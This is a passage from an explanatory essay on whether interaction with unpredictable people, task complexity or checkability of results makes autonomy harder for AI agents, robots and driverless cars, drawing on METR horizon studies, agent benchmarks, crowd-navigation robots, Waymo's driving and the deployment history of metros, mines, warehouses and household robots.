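A small experiment shows how hard it is to predict which changes will make a task harder for a model. The original task was to search a set of folders for a fact in "the AR report". The researchers made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and no longer naming the report. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. In the messier version, it had no name to search for, so it looked more widely.

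### A measure with nobody else in it

Kwa and colleagues say that none of their tasks requires cooperating or competing with people or other agents. The closest are five tasks that involve writing code able to withstand an adversary. The researchers expect other agents to make tasks harder, because the model would have to predict them and coordinate with them in real time, but they can't test this with their data.

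In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors wrote that it had "no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human". The author asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job independently. The measure can't distinguish between these possibilities without tasks that include a manager.

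A leading measure of AI progress therefore excludes the unpredictability of interacting with people. This makes it useful for studying task complexity, because other people can't cause the failures. But a model's horizon could double without the model getting any better at dealing with people.

In mid-2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of work, comparing nine benchmarks and Tesla's driver-assistance system. Horizons on software and reasoning tests were doubling every two to six months, while Tesla's took about 20 months to double. Driving is the only activity in the comparison where other people act, so Tesla's slower doubling fits the view that people slow progress. However, METR had to use an entirely different method for Tesla, and driving also differs from software in how varied its physical conditions are and how much harm a mistake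 can do.

The same comparison shows that AI performance can differ greatly between tasks even when no other people are involved. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning. The paper that introduced OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking a button takes a person little time, so ranking tasks by how long they take people would not predict this weakness.

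Task length is a poor predictor of AI failure in some domains. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and still answered 67% correctly for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suggests that questions about longer videos don't take many more steps to answer. On freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't significantly predict whether o1 could do it.

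### Rating social demands alongside the rest

To find out whether social demands matter in themselves, researchers have to rate them alongside the other demands of the same tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* for 16,108 test questions from 20 benchmarks, a collection they call ADeLe. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above", and had GPT-4o rate every question on each scale. The scales cover skills such as logical reasoning, five fields of knowledge, how unusual a question is, and how long a person would need to answer it.

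One scale rates how much a question requires the model to work out what others believe, want or feel. In a classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look, the model has to keep track of her false belief that the marble is still in the basket. The question may rate 4 on this scale but 0 on the scale for quantitative reasoning.

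The ratings help explain a failure as well as predict it. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on the questions and trained a statistical program to predict each model's successes from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program identified the one the model got right about 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then shuffled one rating at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became, which shows roughly what each rating adds to the others.

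Social reasoning was not among the six most useful features. These were:

- knowing the limits of one's own knowledge
- how hard the answer is to guess
- knowledge of mathematics and other formal sciences
- forming concepts and abstractions
- logical reasoning
- identifying relevant information

With these six alone, the program still picked the right question about 81% of the time. Every rating added something, but on this evidence social demands predict little once the other ratings are taken into account.

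This test was unlikely to find a large effect. Zhou and colleagues count only about 300 social questions, less than 2% of the collection, and most of the benchmarks rate 0 on the social scale. Even if every model failed every social question, shuffling the social rating would barely change the overall accuracy. Related ratings can also contain some of the same information. A question about a false belief requires a model to pick out relevant facts, so part of the social effect may show up under the rating for that skill.

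The models that reason step by step did much better on the social questions than the others, which generally plateaued around level 4. This suggests that much of the difficulty in such questions is ordinary reasoning, though there were only 300 questions and none of the models is newer than early 2025. ADeLe also tests only whether models can infer what someone is thinking, not how well they handle people who adapt, because Sally can't notice that the model has predicted her or change her mind.

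### How the tests compare with real jobs

Tests of AI agents also include few social tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US government's descriptions of 1,016 occupations. A language model matched samples of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to kinds of work and to four groups of skills: taking in information, thinking, producing output, and interacting with others.

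Most testing of AI agents is in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. An estimated 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so agents could in principle attempt it, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the test examples and legal work for 0.3%. Interacting with others is important in most occupations, but benchmarks rarely test it, and only two of the 43 examined are classified as "social".

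Wang and colleagues also compared agents' success across skills, using records of agents at work. They broke each record into steps and measured a task's complexity by the number of steps. Success in software engineering fell sharply as the number of steps rose. Agents did best at thinking and producing output. They did worse, particularly in simpler tasks, at interacting with others and at finding information, which need not involve anyone else.

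Agents succeed less often at tasks that involve other people, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Different benchmarks use different agents, and the breakdown by skill doesn't hold a task's other demands constant. A task that requires coordination may also require a hard search. The weakness with people may be more visible in simpler tasks partly because agents fail at many complex tasks anyway, which leaves less room for a gap. Wang and colleagues also measured complexity by counting steps. They left out how much the steps depend on one another and how much the surroundings change, because task descriptions rarely show these kinds of complexity clearly.

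### Whether anyone can check the result

The main rival explanation is that AI fails where results are hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the lack of a grader, which Narayanan blamed for slow progress in law, may also explain much of AI's trouble with social jobs.

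If a program can grade a task, developers can train a model by having it attempt the task repeatedly and rewarding correct answers. According to the January 2026 note for METR, developers can do this with any automatically graded task, so such tasks tend to overstate how well models do in practice. This fits the similar rates of progress on messy and clean tasks, since a program could grade both.

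Checking can also help during the task, since an agent that can run tests can find its mistakes before it submits. Kwa and colleagues found that two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to guess a hidden mathematical function using few queries. They also read 32 of o1's failed attempts and classed half as premature abandonment, in which the agent submitted nonsense or didn't check its solution. None of these failures involved an unpredictable person. Across METR's tasks, however, recent models don't do clearly better where they can check their score easily. Every task is scored automatically, so there is little variation to study.

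Changing the scoring method is a more direct test. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. The change doesn't make the agent's surroundings less predictable, so interactive unpredictability can't easily explain the drop. But part of the drop may occur only because automatic tests miss faults. That would mean agents are worse at these tasks than their test scores suggest, but it wouldn't show that checkable tasks are easier. A reviewer's unwritten standards are also hidden facts about a person, and an agent could ask about some of them.

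In METR's experiment with its own code, unfamiliarity with the project, rather than human judgment of the work, could explain most of the AI models' failures. Maintainers graded the work of three models from 2024 as they would a colleague's. The models failed in about 30 attempts to add simple comments to ten files, a job that took a maintainer less than five minutes. But an outside contractor needed 93 minutes for the same job, and the models' results across all the jobs were about what the contractors' times predicted.

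Checkability and the presence of other people are separate features, so a task can have either, both or neither.

| | A program can check the result | People have to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else takes part | METR's tasks: horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 | Agents' work scored holistically: a substantial drop |
| A customer or colleague takes part | Phone repairs: success rose from about 50% to 98% or more. Bank tasks: still about 50% | Management and most negotiation: few tests |

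The phone repairs are good evidence for the rival explanation, checkability, because agents learned to do almost all of them even though a customer took part throughout. The bank tasks show the limits of that explanation. A program checks those too, and the likelier obstacle there is the bank's large volume of documents. Checkability therefore seems to be a better predictor of how fast agents can improve than of how hard a job is now.

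The bottom-right cell is the most important for forecasting and has the least evidence. METR notes that most jobs tend to involve other people and to have goals that no program can score, so comparing whole occupations won't easily separate the two factors. Researchers could separate them by comparing how agents do on a negotiation in which a program calculates the value of the final deal and on a report that an agent writes alone and experts grade. If agents did worse at the negotiation even after equal practice at both, that would suggest that the people are the greater source of difficulty.

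## How robots and driverless cars plan around people

Benchmarks for AI agents rarely include other people, but roboticists have had to deal with people since the late 1990s, when a robot called RHINO guided visitors round a museum in Bonn. The roboticists' successes and failures give more direct evidence about unpredictable people than task ratings can.

### Sense, forecast, plan, repeat

A delivery robot or driverless car typically runs the same loop many times a second. It detects nearby people and vehicles and estimates how fast each is moving. For each one, it forecasts several possible paths over the next few seconds and gives each path a probability. It then compares paths it could take itself, rejects those that come too close to someone's forecast position, and picks the best one left. It follows that path for a fraction of a second before starting again with new measurements.

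This repetition lets the robot correct many forecasting errors before they matter. But the robot still has to find a path that looks safe for the next few seconds, and in a crowd there may not be one.

### Why every route looks blocked

Suppose a row of people walks towards the robot across the town square. Each person is half a metre wide, and the gaps between them are 2.5 metres. The robot is 0.6 metres wide, so it could easily pass through a gap. But it doesn't know exactly where the people are heading, so it assumes each person could drift up to half a metre per second to either side.

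| Seconds ahead | Width each person might occupy | Gap that looks safe | Does the robot fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | Yes |
| 1 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | Yes |
| 2 | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | No |
| 3 | 3.5 m | None | No |

If the people walk at 1.3 metres per second and the robot moves towards them at 0.3, they are about five metres apart three seconds before they meet. At that distance, the forecast shows no gaps in the row. Gaps reappear as the row gets closer, but in a busy square there is another row behind it.

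When a robot's surroundings are complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

Several research groups tried to solve this problem with better forecasts, but Trautman and Krause argued that individual forecasts and their uncertainty "have little to do with the frozen robot problem". Suppose the people in the row walk closer together, with gaps of only 0.4 metres, and the robot knows exactly where each of them would go if it weren't there. Based on this forecast, it can't get through. But two neighbours would each step 15 centimetres aside as it approached, widening the gap to 0.7 metres. The planner misses this gap because it treats people as moving obstacles whose paths don't depend on what the robot does.

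### Forecasting the robot and the people together

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to forecast everyone's path jointly, including the robot's. In simplified form, the probability of a combination of paths is

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) ∝ ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R) · p(f_1) · … · p(f_n).

Here f_R is the robot's path and f_1 to f_n are the paths of the n people. Each p on the right is a forecast of one of these paths, considered alone. The factor ψ is close to zero if any two paths come too near each other at the same moment, and close to one if everybody stays well apart. The robot looks for the most probable combination of paths and follows its own path in it.

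Suppose a forecast that considers a walker on her own gives an 80% chance that she goes straight and a 20% chance that she steps aside. If the robot goes straight, ψ is 0.01 when she does the same and 1 when she steps aside. Multiplying each chance by ψ gives weights of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for going straight and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for stepping aside. The chance that she steps aside therefore rises from 20% to 0.2 / 0.208, or about 96%.

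That confidence comes from a general assumption that people avoid collisions, not from anything the robot has observed about this walker. The assumption may be wrong if she is reading her phone.

### A robot in a cafeteria

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea in a university cafeteria. The robot had to travel six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain while five to thirty people got lunch. It completed 488 runs over about three months. In dense crowds people hardly noticed it at first, so the researchers gave it a sun hat and built it up to the size of a human torso.

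The runs they counted as unsafe were near misses, in which the operator had to make an emergency stop because the robot was within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

| How the planner forecast people | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person independently, with several possible goals | 126 | 63% | 63% |
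| Jointly with the robot, with one goal per person | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Jointly with the robot, with several possible goals | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The last column corrects for the joint planners doing more of their runs in thin crowds. It weights each planner's results at each crowd density to match the mix of densities that the independent planner faced. This reduces the best planner's advantage from more than threefold to twofold. Some densities had fewer than ten runs, so the adjusted figures are rough.

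The simpler joint planner was safer than the independent planner even though its model of where each person was going was cruder, which supports Trautman and Krause's diagnosis. The independent planner often tried to creep along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough.

Joint forecasting made planning safer in dense crowds but failed in the densest ones. At 0.55 people per square metre and above, the independent planner was unsafe in more than 80% of runs, while the best joint planner stayed below 30% up to a density of 0.65. Above 0.8, when people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, both kinds consistently failed. Human operators using a remote control also found such crowds extremely hard.

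A much simpler planner shows why difficulty and safety risk need separate measures. It moved the robot straight towards its goal and, every tenth of a second, chose the fastest speed that looked safe for the next half second, the time the robot needed to stop. It had no unsafe runs, but when the crowd density was above 0.55, the robot stopped moving forward until the crowd thinned.

Not everyone in the cafeteria made room for the robot. When one person noticed that it turned on the spot to look for a clear path, they kept moving around to stay in front of it.

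Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) later tried another remedy in *Frozone*, which forecasts where pedestrians would leave a robot stuck and steers it around those areas. In difficult indoor tests, it reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. But freezing remains a problem for planners that forecast people's movements and then plan around them, according to *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026).

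### Merging in front of another driver

Driverless cars face a similar problem when they change lanes. Suppose one could merge ten metres in front of a human driver who is going two metres per second faster. If she keeps her speed, the gap will close in five seconds, so a planner that treats her car as a moving obstacle will wait and merge behind her. But if she brakes gently, at one metre per second squared, she will match the driverless car's speed in two seconds and close only two metres of the gap. A planner that predicts her braking can merge in front.

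Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that works this way. In a poster on the method, which includes a lane merge like this one, Sadigh and colleagues write the car's choice as

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)).

Here x is the current situation, u_R is a possible series of actions by the car, and u_H*(x, u_R) is the human driver's best response to those actions. R_R scores the result for the car. The planner considers different series of actions, estimates how the driver would respond to each, and picks the one with the best score. It can therefore choose an action for its effect on the driver.

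The planner found some of these effects without any programmed signals. It blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and it backed up slightly at a junction so that a driver would go first. A user study suggested that people responded as intended.

Waiting behind is close to the minimax choice, since it is safe whatever the driver does. Merging in front saves time but gives less protection, and if the driver doesn't brake, the planner will have caused the danger. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the method also treats the car as a leader and the driver as a follower. A driver who speeds up to discourage the merge isn't acting as a follower.

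Estimating a response to every possible manoeuvre also takes a lot of computation. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) reduce it in *INTERACT* by assuming that people respond more to what a car appears to be trying to do, such as merging early, than to its exact path. For each of a few such intentions, their planner forecasts other people's responses once. It then improves the car's path, with a penalty for changing it so much that the forecast no longer applies. The planner set a new record on nuPlan, a simulation based on recorded driving, with its largest gains in scenes with close interaction.

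Before that, the strongest nuPlan planners that accounted for other road users assumed that everyone would keep a constant velocity. More sophisticated forecasts of people's reactions had not improved the planners' driving.

### When pedestrians know the car will stop

These planners assume that people will give way, but people can also rely on the machine to yield. The urban-planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to analyse this in an article published online in 2016 and in print in 2018. He compares crossing the road to a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither yields.

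Suppose a pedestrian loses ten seconds by waiting at a crossing, and considers being hit as bad as losing a million seconds. She should step out only if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 100,000. If human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 20,000, stepping out has an expected loss of 50 seconds, so she waits. If driverless cars fail to stop 1 time in a million, the expected loss is one second, so she steps out. Better forecasting wouldn't help the car get through, because she will step out anyway.

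According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, his model suggests that pedestrians will be able to step out in front of driverless cars with impunity. He thinks this could make neighbourhoods better for pedestrians but also slow the adoption of driverless cars. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagines Manhattan gridlocked in 2050.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a vehicle that doesn't always yield. The vehicle becomes more likely to slow down as a pedestrian gets closer, but is never certain to. Each of 27 people crossed in front of it 20 times, and pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to match its speed. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yields, so it can't show whether the uncertainty made people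 more cautious.

Some pedestrians adapted to the safety rules by taking more risks, because they knew that an operator in the vehicle would cut its power if necessary. The operator had to do so three times. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one.

### Evidence from real traffic

Human drivers seem to treat driverless cars differently too, leaving smaller gaps when they cut in front of them. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from Waymo's cars to compare 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo car and 9.57 metres for the human-driven cars. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

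This may be because drivers take advantage of a car they expect to give way, or because they correctly think it is more likely to brake in time. Waymo's cars also leave more space in front of them, which might affect where people cut in. The smaller median gap doesn't necessarily mean the cut-ins were more dangerous. Gaps under five metres were less common in front of the Waymo car (9.1%, compared with 14.4%), and in 91% of cut-ins in front of it, the two vehicles weren't getting closer at that moment. The recordings come from a dataset first published in 2021, so they can't show whether drivers have become bolder since.

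Passengers have noticed similar behaviour. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one said that the car "keeps letting others go", and another said that other cars "dare to cut in front of it". The interviews did not measure how often this happened. Trust may also affect how pedestrians behave. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a survey of 589 people in China in which those who trusted driverless cars more were more willing to cross in front of them. The survey used videos, so it measured what people said they would do.

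Waymo has made its cars more assertive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco because the streets are so busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One pedestrian said a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he passed in front of it.

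Ludwick didn't say that the change was a response to people exploiting the cars, and some of it has little to do with adaptation. One of his examples was crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. This is a matter of task complexity, because the car has to choose between two traffic rules and the truck driver isn't reacting to it.

Even before that article, the cars didn't always give way. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen cases of Waymo cars driving past while he was trying to use a crossing. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo said that a car might not stop if the cars beside it didn't, and Fowler replied that California law requires the car to stop. Pedestrians who have seen this have less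 reason to assume, as in Millard-Ball's model, that a driverless car will always yield, but the car gains that advantage by giving them less protection.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Waymo runs public tests of how well programs forecast the movements of road users. As Waymo's *Motion Prediction* explains, a program receives data on one second of movement and forecasts the next eight. It may submit six possible paths for each road user, and the error is the distance between the true path and the closest of the six. The forecast counts as a miss if none of the six is close enough.

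Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* describes a harder version that uses pairs of interacting road users. At least one of the six forecasts has to be right about both. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the following results, including those of the program that won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge.

| Test | Program | Misses | Average error | Error at the end of the forecast |
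|---|---|---|---|---|
| One road user | ModeSeq | 12% | 0.53 m | 1.08 m |
| Interacting pair | Parallel ModeSeq, the 2025 winner | 38% | 0.77 m | 1.69 m |
| Interacting pair | Waymo's simple baseline | 78% | 1.91 m | 5.03 m |

The rise from 12% to 38% doesn't show what share of the error comes from close interactions. If a program misses 12% of individual road users and its misses are independent, it will miss at least one member of a pair about 23% of the time, even if the pair's interaction makes neither harder to predict. The pair test also requires the program to get both right in the same forecast, and Waymo chose the pairs partly for their interesting behaviour.

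Comparing calm scenes with busy ones doesn't answer the question either. *Post-interactive Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that prediction errors grew with the level of interaction, but its most interactive scenes also had more traffic and more turning vehicles. A better test would be to forecast the same vehicle's path with and without information about its neighbours.

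The errors would also be larger for a car that has to act, because there is no way to know in advance which of the six forecasts will be closest. These tests use recorded traffic, so they measure how well a program predicts what people did given how the recording car drove. Planning also requires predicting what they would have done if the car had merged, which the recording can't show.

### What data can and cannot fix

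Data has partly solved the problem of predicting what people will do. Much of the progress has been in predicting ordinary variation in behavior and hidden intentions, such as whether a driver is about to turn. The best program mispredicts half as many pairs of interacting road users as Waymo's baseline, although better program design also contributed to this improvement.

More data alone doesn't teach a program how people make room. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that recorded driving is mostly lane keeping, so programs that learn by copying it have few difficult interactions to learn from. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) found that networks often needed explicit help to learn how road users affect one another. No rule for providing that help worked best on every dataset, and on some, assuming that road users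 moved independently worked better. In the cafeteria, most of the improvement came from changing what the planner assumed about people, not from better forecasts of each person.

Adaptation is harder to solve with data, because existing data only shows how people respond to the way the cars drive now. The 7.58-metre gap describes how drivers behaved around the Waymo cars in those recordings, and it may change as the cars become more assertive. Operators can keep measuring such changes, and Waymo had logged over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. But the company can't collect data on how pedestrians respond to a bolder car until it puts that car on the street.

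## When machines took over mines, railways, warehouses, roads and homes

Engineers can avoid having to predict what people will do by keeping them out of the machine's way. If unpredictable people are the main obstacle to autonomy, machines should have begun working unattended first in places few people can enter and last in places open to everyone. The dates broadly fit this pattern, but closed settings differ from open ones in much more than the number of people, and some of the exceptions are hard to dismiss.

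### When each setting began

The metro length in the table comes from a study by the operator RATP Dev, reported in Railway PRO's *Study*. GlobalData counted the mine trucks for Mining Technology, and the International Transport Forum counted the ports, many of which automate only their cranes. The taxi figure is Waymo's own, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), and the truck mileage is from *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026).

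| Setting | Unattended since | Who can get in the way | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metros | 1981, Kobe | Almost nobody | Over 2,300 km of line |
| Port vehicles | 1993, Rotterdam | Almost nobody | 53 automated terminals in 2021 |
| Mars rovers | 1997 | Nobody | Six rovers |
| Robot vacuum cleaners | 2002 | Families and pets | Tens of millions sold |
| Fenced warehouse robots | Mid-2000s | A few trained staff | A million robots at Amazon in 2025, including unfenced ones |
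| Mine trucks | 2008, Chile | Trained staff, mostly in vehicles | About 3,700 in the four leading countries, July 2025 |
| City taxis | 2020, Phoenix | Anyone | Over 500,000 rides a week |
| Highway trucks | 2025, Texas | Other drivers | 440,000 miles by June 2026 |
| Freeway taxis | 2025, California and Phoenix | Other drivers | Paused in November 2026 |

A busy metro has far more people around it than a mine does, but they don't make driving the train much harder because they can rarely get onto the track.

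The robot vacuum cleaner is the exception. iRobot began selling the Roomba 18 years before Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public, and sold it for homes with children and pets. The Roomba could not predict what they would do, but it was light and slow enough to bump into an ankle without hurting anyone.

A closed setting makes autonomy possible but doesn't guarantee that it becomes common. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the international public transport association UITP, covers only railways with an exclusive right-of-way, which keeps other traffic off the track. Yet only 9% of the world's metro length ran without staff aboard in 2023, according to Rollingstock World, 42 years after Kobe's driverless line opened. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) projected that the total length of driverless lines would triple between the end of 2018 and 2023 if confirmed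 projects went to plan. It rose by about two-thirds, from 1,026 km to 1,686 km.

The spread of driverless trucks in mining depends on more than how empty or orderly the mines are. Caterpillar put its first six commercial driverless trucks to work in 2013 and had more than 150 five years later (Caterpillar, 2018). By September 2022, more than 550 trucks used its system (Caterpillar, *Milestone*, 2022). Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class in 2026 (Pitts, 2026). The sharpest rise was in China, which went from 562 driverless trucks in July 2024 to 2,090 a year later, while Australia went from 927 to 1,024. Chinese mines can't have become empty or orderly enough in a year to explain that rise, so most of it must have other causes, such as cheaper trucks or more investment.

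### What a fence changes

Suppose the town fenced off a lane across the square for the delivery robot. The fence would keep out the teenagers who like to block the robot, along with pushchairs, café tables and dropped shopping, so the robot would cross the same clear 80 metres on every trip. If the robot hit someone who had climbed over, that person would bear much of the blame. The robot's record would improve, but nobody could tell from the record alone how much of the improvement came from keeping out the teenagers.

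Mines combine these changes. Staff grade the haul roads, and the trucks drive the same loops between the diggers and the crusher. Other vehicles in the driverless zone have to carry equipment that broadcasts their position by radio, so a truck doesn't have to recognise a pickup by sight. Skillings (2026), a mining publication, reports that driverless haulage has spread beyond iron ore into gold, coal and gravel. The requirements it lists include controls on how driverless and staffed machines meet, strong procedures for people entering the driverless zone, and digital maps that staff update as the routes change. It adds that performance also depends on the quality of the road and on how consistently the diggers load the trucks. The Chinese supplier CiDi reports that one person can remotely supervise about 100 trucks in some mines, but Pitts warns that this ratio depends on the mine's layout,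 its traffic and the number of exceptions that need a person.

The mining company also owns the road and employs or contracts nearly everybody on it, so it can dismiss a driver who ignores the rules. A taxi company has no such power over pedestrians, and it may have to pay for an accident that a pedestrian helped to cause.

Operators usually remove people and clutter together, so deployment records rarely show how much each contributes to the difficulty and risk. Mars is the closest example of removing only the people, because it still has the rocks, slopes and hidden soft ground of an uncleared yard. In 2009 the rover Spirit broke through a thin crust into loose sand, and NASA never got it out. The rover Perseverance later drove 17.7 km in its first Martian year and used its own navigation software for 88% of the distance, but its top speed is about 150 metres an hour, a distance a mine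 truck can cover in well under a minute.

So removing people is not enough to make fast driving possible, although the gap in speed overstates the effect of clutter. Very little power and a slow, radiation-resistant computer also limit the rover's speed. Its designers had good reason to be cautious, since nobody can tow it if it gets stuck. Radio signals from Earth can take more than 20 minutes to arrive, which makes steering by remote control impractical. The rover's early date in the table therefore reflects how badly NASA needed autonomy as well as how feasible it was.

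Some metros show the reverse, with orderly tracks that people can reach. Vancouver's trains have run without drivers since the mid-1980s, and its original stations have no platform doors. Sensors stop the trains if somebody falls or climbs onto the track. Paris, by contrast, fitted platform doors throughout Line 1, which opened in 1900, when it converted the line to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012. Platform doors are therefore useful but not essential on a railway, where rails steer the trains and signals keep them apart. Community of Metros' *Research* lists the doors as one part of a conversion, alongside staffing, emergency management and the integration of new systems with old ones.

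Ding and Wang argue that it is easier to redesign an environment for agents than to build agents that can tolerate any disorder. They are writing about digital platforms, but most of the early dates in the table support their argument. The drawback is that the machine can work only where somebody has redesigned the environment.

### Letting people back in

Warehouses have since removed some of their fences. The robots that Amazon acquired with Kiva Systems in 2012 carry shelves around a floor that staff normally stay out of. Workers have to go in to pick up fallen goods, so Amazon gave them vests with a transmitter that makes nearby robots slow down or take another route. In 2022 Amazon introduced Proteus, a robot that moves carts through areas where people are working and stops if someone steps in front of it.

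For robot arms, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016 sets out how this can be safe. One method limits how hard the arm may press on each part of the body. Another keeps a minimum distance from people, so that the robot can always stop before anyone reaches it. In simplified form, the distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + b.

Here v_h is the person's speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the robot's. The robot takes time t_r to react and t_s to stop, and covers a distance b while braking. A light robot moving at one metre per second might react in 0.1 seconds and stop in another 0.4. It needs 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres of clearance. A heavily loaded one that takes 1.5 seconds to stop needs about 3.4 metres, plus an allowance for sensor errors. In a three-metre aisle, it would have to slow down or stop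 whenever anyone came near.

The formula is designed for the worst case, in which the person walks straight at the robot, much as a minimax strategy is designed for the worst opponent. Warehouses could therefore let people back in without having to predict their movements, but the robots had to move more slowly and carry lighter loads. The people were also trained employees, who had less reason to block a robot than the teenagers in the square.

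### Homes when the family is out

Household chores are hard for robots even when no one else is home. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 contest organised by Stanford researchers, tested programs in simulated houses with no other people in them. It set 50 chores, such as picking up rubbish, putting away Halloween decorations and cooking hot dogs, and gave entrants 10,000 recorded demonstrations to learn from. The winning program scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. None of the shortfall came from interference by other people, though some may have come from faults in the simulation. Newer programs may well do better.

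Part of the difficulty is that homes vary, and training data from many homes can reduce that part. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that after training in about 100 homes, its robot did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a version that had trained there. Long chores that involve handling many objects remained hard. When 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators guide the robot through chores it didn't know.

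The slow arrival of household robots that can handle objects is the strongest evidence in the deployment record that task complexity makes autonomy harder, and it fits Moravec's paradox. A wrong move in an empty kitchen usually breaks a plate at most, so caution explains little of the delay. The household machines that succeeded earlier avoided most of the handling. A robot vacuum only has to move across the floor. A dishwasher is a closed box with racks that hold every plate in a known position, and a person still does the difficult work of loading it.

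### City streets before freeways

Waymo's street and freeway services make a better comparison than mines and taxis, because one company developed both with much the same technology. According to Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, Waymo's cars could drive on freeways with an employee supervising by 2013. Lee says freeways are simpler in many ways, because the car mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance, and is unlikely to meet pedestrians, cyclists or complicated junctions. Waymo should therefore have opened freeways first, whether the main obstacle was unpredictable people or task complexity.

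Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, as ABC News reports, but did not carry members of the public on freeways until November 2025. It had announced driverless freeway tests with employees in January 2024, in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). Waymo is also starting with streets before freeways in Dallas. It opened its service on Dallas streets to everyone in August 2026, before driverless freeway testing had started there, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

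Lack of demand doesn't explain the wait. Lee describes a 21-mile race across Phoenix in 2023 in which a Tesla took about 26 minutes by freeway and a Waymo car, which couldn't use the freeway, took nearly 55.

Waymo has given several reasons. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) quotes its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" without a human backup. The company had also cited caution about high speeds, according to the San Antonio Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time*. At 65 miles per hour, a car has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25. Braking firmly on a dry road, it needs about 70 metres to stop instead of about 10, so it has to recognise obstacles from much further away.

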